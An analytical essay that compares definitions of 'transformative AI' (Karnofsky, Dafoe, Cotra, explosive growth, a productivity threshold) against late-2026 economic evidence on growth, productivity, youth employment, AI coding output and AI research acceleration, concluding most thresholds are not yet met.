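Defining transformative AI by a capability made sense for the conference. If the term meant AI that speeds up productivity growth, transformative AI would do so by definition, and Jones's study of bottlenecks would have no subject. But readers can go wrong by applying a finding about a "country of geniuses" to any AI that triples productivity growth, because such an AI might be much less capable and might leave most people's jobs in place.

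Philip Trammell and Korinek similarly moved from defining transformative AI by its economic effects to deriving those effects. An earlier summary of their survey says that AI may be transformative because it may end steady growth or workers' stable share of income. In the later summary, they start from systems that can automate essentially all work and ask what would follow. They conclude that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth and lower workers' share, while automating research alone might not.

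*The Economics of p(doom)* sets the capability higher still, at machines that can, without help, do every economically valuable task better than people. It lists forecasts ranging from 2027 to 2047, but they are not all for the same capability. Cotra's, for example, was for software that could speed up world growth tenfold, while the 2047 date comes from a survey about machines that outperform people at every task. Some of the twenty-year spread may therefore reflect differences in what people were forecasting rather than disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

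In Brookings' *Machines of mind*, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek cite a finding that software engineers could work up to twice as fast with an AI tool, and they call this gain in a single occupation "a transformative effect". If programmers' pay made up 1% of all costs in the economy, doubling their speed would produce a one-time cut of about 0.5% in total costs, whereas the 2025 threshold requires at least two extra percentage points of productivity growth every year.

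### "We Must Act Now"

The comparison with the industrial revolution remained in use. In December 2025, three months after the working paper, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, published *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2*. It described transformative AI as technology that could bring economic change comparable to the industrial revolution, "but with far greater speed and scope".

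On 13 July 2026, Brynjolfsson, Agrawal and Korinek released a public statement with Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Two days later, Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported nearly 2,000 signatories.

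The signatories say that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. They warn that this could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". They foresee possible mass job losses and major gains in living standards. They urge economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study "the economics of transformative AI" and to steer AI towards complementing people. They do not define "transformative AI" or mention a productivity threshold.

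Leaving out a number probably made it easier for people with very different expectations to sign. Acemoglu signed despite his low estimate of AI's effect on productivity. In his comment on the statement, he said AI needs to be redirected to benefit workers and society, which someone can support without expecting rapid growth. The other signatories include the left-leaning economist Paul Krugman, the right-leaning historian Niall Ferguson and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Their agreement is good evidence that many prominent people think a very large change is possible and worth preparing for, but much weaker evidence about how likely the change is, because the statement uses only "may" and "could".

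The organisers were most concerned about speed. Korinek, who was on leave from his university to work at Anthropic, said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but might have only a few years to adapt to AI. Much slower change would meet the 2025 threshold. At three to five times normal productivity growth, output per worker would take 32 to 52 years to rise tenfold. A tenfold rise in ten years would require growth of about 26% a year.

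## What each definition says about AI at the end of 2026

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That is fast for a rich country but far below the growth threshold of 30% a year, so transformative AI has not arrived by that definition. Other definitions depend on what AI could do, or on changes that growth figures leave out, and some of them give a different answer.

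### Output, productivity and pay

A single quarter is weak evidence. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Brown (2026) reports that the annual rate has ranged from 0.1% to 4.3% since the start of 2025. The first official estimate for the third quarter was only 3.4%. In RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026), Michael Pearce of the forecasting firm Oxford Economics partly credits a "rampant AI boom" and expects growth to depend increasingly on investment. A data centre adds to output while people are building and equipping it, even if its systems never make anyone more productive.

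Output per hour outside farming rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to official data in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. Output per hour is now nearly 5% higher than it would have been at the old rate. But this period began three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic, so AI can explain only part of the gain.

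Total factor productivity grew by 0.8% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Output rose by 2.6%, while capital and labour together rose by 1.7%. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) lists productivity growth of 3.9% in 2021, −1.1% in 2022, 1.6% in 2023 and 1.5% in 2024. Average growth from 2021 to 2025 was 1.3% a year.

Nordhaus's tests for an approaching growth explosion give mixed results. Workers' share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, so capital's share is rising, as his tests require. However, workers' share has been falling since about 2000, long before generative AI. Capital grew by 2.7% in 2025, barely faster than output, and total factor productivity growth slowed for the second year running. Real hourly pay rose by only 1.0% over the year to the third quarter,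 although pay growth should speed up as an explosion approaches.

### Jobs

The clearest sign of an effect on employment is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records from the company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how far language models could automate their tasks. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations has fallen by about 11% since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while employment in the other three fifths has risen by about 10%. Employment in the exposed group has therefore fallen by about 19% relative to the other group.

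Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall, and the study found no widespread displacement.

It is less clear how much of the gap AI caused. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates for an earlier version of the result. Since then the gap has widened from 15% to 19%, although interest rates peaked long ago. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, points to studies that found weaker hiring of young workers exposed to AI in the United States and Britain. But the gap shrinks after allowing for education, national surveys show a smaller one, and some of the divergence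 began before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen present their figures as early warning signs and make no causal claim.

AI is widely used, but its measured effects have so far been small. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite estimates that nearly half of American workers use AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

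### Karnofsky's definitions

These figures show no transition on the scale that Definition 1 requires. They can't show whether AI developments have already locked one in, which Muehlhauser thought could happen decades before anyone saw the results.

The work test in Definition 2 depends on what AI can do, so employment is poor evidence of whether AI meets it. Firms may keep workers whom a machine could replace, or dismiss workers for other reasons. Direct comparisons of AI systems with workers are more useful. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems matched or beat professionals nearly half the time on economically valuable tasks. Newer systems are more capable, but the tasks in such studies are well defined, while an employee often has to work out what the task is and notice when something has gone wrong.

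Even AI that was excellent at office work could fail the work test. Suppose office work earned 60% of the world's wages in 2016 and AI could do three-quarters of it, by value, without help and at a competitive price. That would cover 45% of wages, just short of half. To pass, AI would have to do nearly all office work, or a good deal of physical work as well. AI therefore probably does not pass the test. A trial on a sample of 2016 jobs, weighted by wages and with no human help, could change that conclusion even if the economy stayed the same.

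AI has not clearly passed the research test either. AI already does much of the work in AI development, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* still treats systems that can fully build their own successors as a future possibility. Moreover, Karnofsky's test is about inventing some other technology, such as a new energy source, which may require laboratories as well as code.

### Dafoe's radical changes

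On the most natural reading, today's systems meet Dafoe's 2018 definition. They are "advanced" in his sense because they are much more capable than the systems of that year. Beyond that, the definition requires only that they could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. The surveillance that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought a rich government could already build in 2021 would meet this requirement if it let rulers end organised opposition.

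Nothing in the American economic data looks radical yet. The division of income comes closest. Output per hour rose by 2.1% over the past year and real hourly pay by 1.0%. If that difference lasted ten years, and the prices of what workers make and what they buy rose equally fast, workers' share of output would fall from 53% to about 48%. People would disagree about whether that is a radical change in wealth.

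A stable share of income for workers is also one of the two regularities in Trammell and Korinek's earlier definition. A record low in that share suggests that this regularity may be breaking, but it is too early to say that AI is the cause, because the decline began long before generative AI.

### Software and cyber operations

To count as narrowly transformative, AI must have the potential to cause practically irreversible change in one domain. Software development is a natural candidate because programmers adopted AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers who now appear not to use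 AI may be using it privately.

The tools came in three generations: software that completes a line as the programmer types, agents that edit code alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. These are the estimated effects of adopting all three:

| What developers produce | Multiple of the earlier amount |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
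| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gains shrink at each step towards a finished product because people still have to review the code and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, so extra code is a very poor substitute for reviewers. A simplified example with one stage of human work shows how much this matters:

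Y = (0.5/X³ + 0.5/H³)^(−1/3)

Here Y is finished software, X is code and H is human effort, and all three start at 1. If AI doubles the code while human effort stays the same, finished software rises by 21%. Even with unlimited code, finished software rises by only 26%. To raise it much further, AI would also have to take over the human work of reviewing.

Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, but use of new apps in the first three months after release did not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The data leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves, where the benefits could be larger.

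Estimates for programmers as a whole are much smaller than estimates for people who adopt every tool. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes a study of over 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. The study estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this has raised the amount of code people contribute online by 3.6%.

In 2026 a software company could still undo most of this change. If it stopped using AI and returned to its old pace, its releases would fall by about a quarter. Going back could become much harder as AI-written code accumulates, because a team may not be able to maintain seventeen times as much code by hand. Firms might also run short of experienced programmers a decade later if young people can't get their first jobs, and training more experts would take years even if a government paid for it.

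Cyber operations, meaning attacks on computer systems and the defence against them, are a stronger candidate. Users are often slow to install corrections for flaws in programs. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack shut down computers in British hospitals through a flaw that Microsoft had corrected two months earlier. AI that turns newly found flaws into attacks within hours could leave defenders permanently behind. But companies could use the same AI to find flaws before releasing a program, so defenders might catch up after a few bad years.

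The spread of the tools would be much harder to reverse. Once thousands of people have copied the files of a model that can carry out attacks, no government can recall every copy. The knowledge of how to build such models would also survive, as with nuclear weapons. AI therefore plausibly meets the first level's test of potential through cyber operations, even if not through software. It is too early to tell whether AI has already changed either domain irreversibly, because both are still changing quickly.

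### Change as broad as electricity's

There is a strong case that AI has the potential to reach the middle level. The same language models write programs, answer customers and summarise legal documents, and nearly half of American workers already use AI. It would be surprising if a technology spreading and improving so fast had only shallow effects in most of these uses, though that remains possible.

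The actual change is much smaller, as Bekar and colleagues' test of imagining a technology gone shows. Losing electricity would be a catastrophe, but if all generative AI vanished tomorrow, most organisations could return to the methods they used in 2022. They would lose time and money, and some AI companies would collapse, but hospitals would still treat patients and shops would still have food.

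There is also no pervasive productivity bonus. Manufacturing output per hour grew at an annual rate of 0.3% in the third quarter, compared with 3.6% for all nonfarm businesses. Quarterly figures for a single sector are unreliable, but the executives' answers support the same conclusion. AI probably meets the middle level's requirement for potential but not its requirement for effect. Evidence that productivity had risen similarly across most industries, and that essential services could no longer run without AI, would change the conclusion about effect.

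### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

AI could reach the third level, on the scale of the industrial revolution, by improving itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask when such progress would keep accelerating with no increase in researchers or computers. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI makes research more productive, and more research produces better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of three elasticities:

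return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms

If the product is above one, progress speeds up by itself. If it is below one, progress slows unless people keep adding researchers, computers or data.

They set the return to research at about one because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, and estimate the third elasticity at 6.5. The second elasticity must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

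Their rough estimate is a 9% productivity gain per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025. At that time, AI's benefit to engineers was uncertain. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be about 4% per point.

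The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so a 9% gain would exceed it. But research effort may be growing faster than they assumed, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The evidence leans against a self-sustaining acceleration in 2026 but does not rule one out.

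Waiting for a visible acceleration may not settle the matter either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which AI progress can become self-amplifying before anyone notices it speeding up, and can also be fast without being self-amplifying.

Even a real acceleration might not spread to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise output. AI may improve fastest at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and remain much weaker at managing people or running a clinic. The industry may also run short of computing power, because local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

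Whether today's AI has the potential for radical change is therefore not yet decidable. The radical change itself has not happened.

### The growth and productivity thresholds

World output is growing far more slowly than 30% a year, so explosive growth in Davidson's sense has not begun. An American boom alone could hardly produce it, because the United States accounts for only about a quarter of world output. If the US economy grew by 30% while the rest of the world grew by 3%, the world economy would grow by about 10%.

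Cotra's definition is harder to judge because software can qualify before firms use it widely, so low growth might only reflect slow adoption. But the developers whom Demirer and colleagues studied had already adopted AI, and they released only 30% more software. If human bottlenecks are as strong in other industries, wider use of current systems would produce far less than a tenfold acceleration. Cotra's definition is probably not met, though it would be if AI systems could also do the reviewing, managing and physical work.

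The 2025 productivity threshold is not met either. It requires total factor productivity to grow by 3% to 5% a year, compared with a normal rate of about 1%. Productivity growth would have reached 3% in 2025 only if output had grown by about 4.7% instead of 2.6%. Productivity grew fast enough in 2021, at 3.9%, but the economy was then recovering from the pandemic and ChatGPT did not exist. Only sustained growth can show that the threshold has been met. Measured growth may be too low because of unrecorded investment of the kind behind the J-curve, but it would have to be too low by more than two percentage points in a year.

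### Forecasts against the same thresholds

Acemoglu estimated that AI will add less than 1% to total factor productivity in ten years. He assumed that AI would profitably take over about 5% of the economy's tasks, measured by value, and make them about 14% cheaper. Multiplying the two gives about 0.7%, and he thought the true figure would be lower because later tasks would be harder for AI. The version he published in 2025 kept the estimate below 1%.

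By Acemoglu's method, if AI made half of all tasks 44% cheaper, it would produce the 22% gain that the lower productivity threshold requires, although the method becomes unreliable for changes that large. His disagreement with more optimistic economists is therefore mostly about the share of tasks affected and the saving on each. He took the savings from studies of early AI tools, so evidence from newer systems could raise his estimate even if he used the same method.

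Business leaders expect more than Acemoglu does, but far less than the threshold of three times normal productivity growth. The executives in the survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% on average over the next three years and output by 0.8%, which implies slightly fewer workers. At the threshold rate, output per worker would rise by about 9% more than usual in three years.

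Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to have large effects. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that it will take decades to spread through the economy because organisations, laws and habits change slowly, however fast the technology improves. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Someone could accept their argument and still think that AI will reach Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level.

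Forecasts of AI progress are often more dramatic than forecasts of its economic effects. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI that could build its own successor by the end of 2028. They also cite a 2025 study in which experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, estimated the chance that growth in effective computing, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Neither forecast is about economic output, so Clark and Acemoglu could both be right if AI learns to do AI research long before it can do most other work.

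### Disputes about the word

Replacing "transformative" with a specific claim shows which disagreements remain. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with anyone who expects 30% growth by 2035, whatever either side calls it, because they make different predictions about how quickly organisations can change. Better data could also settle whether Acemoglu's 5% is the right figure, how strong human bottlenecks are, and how much each index point adds to research productivity.

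By contrast, two economists might both expect AI to change most industries within thirty years but never to push growth above 5%. They agree about the future even if only one of them calls AI transformative.

| Definition | Threshold | Evidence in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, Definition 1 | AI brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Ordinary growth and no widespread job displacement | Not met; whether a transition is locked in is not yet decidable |
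| Karnofsky's work test | AI can do most 2016 jobs, or work earning over half of 2016 wages, unaided and at competitive cost | AI matched professionals on nearly half of test tasks in 2025; people still review its work | Probably not met |
| Dafoe, 2018 | AI could radically change welfare, wealth or power | Governments can build powerful surveillance; no radical change in American economic data | Met as potential, on the most natural reading |
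| Narrowly transformative AI | Potential for practically irreversible change mainly in one domain | Coding has changed greatly; nobody can recall attack tools once they spread | Plausibly met as potential; effect not yet decidable |
| Middle-level transformative AI | The same potential across most important aspects of life | Wide use, but nine in ten executives report no effect on productivity or employment | Probably met as potential; effect not met |
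| Radically transformative AI | Middle level, plus potential for change like the industrial revolution's | Rough estimate of 9% more research productivity per index point, where 15% is needed | Potential not yet decidable; effect not met |
| Cotra | Software would raise world growth tenfold if used wherever profitable | Developers who adopted AI tools released 30% more software | Probably not met |
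| Explosive growth | World output grows by more than 30% a year | Best recent American quarter: 4.3% at an annual rate | Not met |
| 2025 productivity threshold | Total factor productivity grows at three to five times its historical average | 0.8% in 2025, against 3% to 5% needed | Not met |
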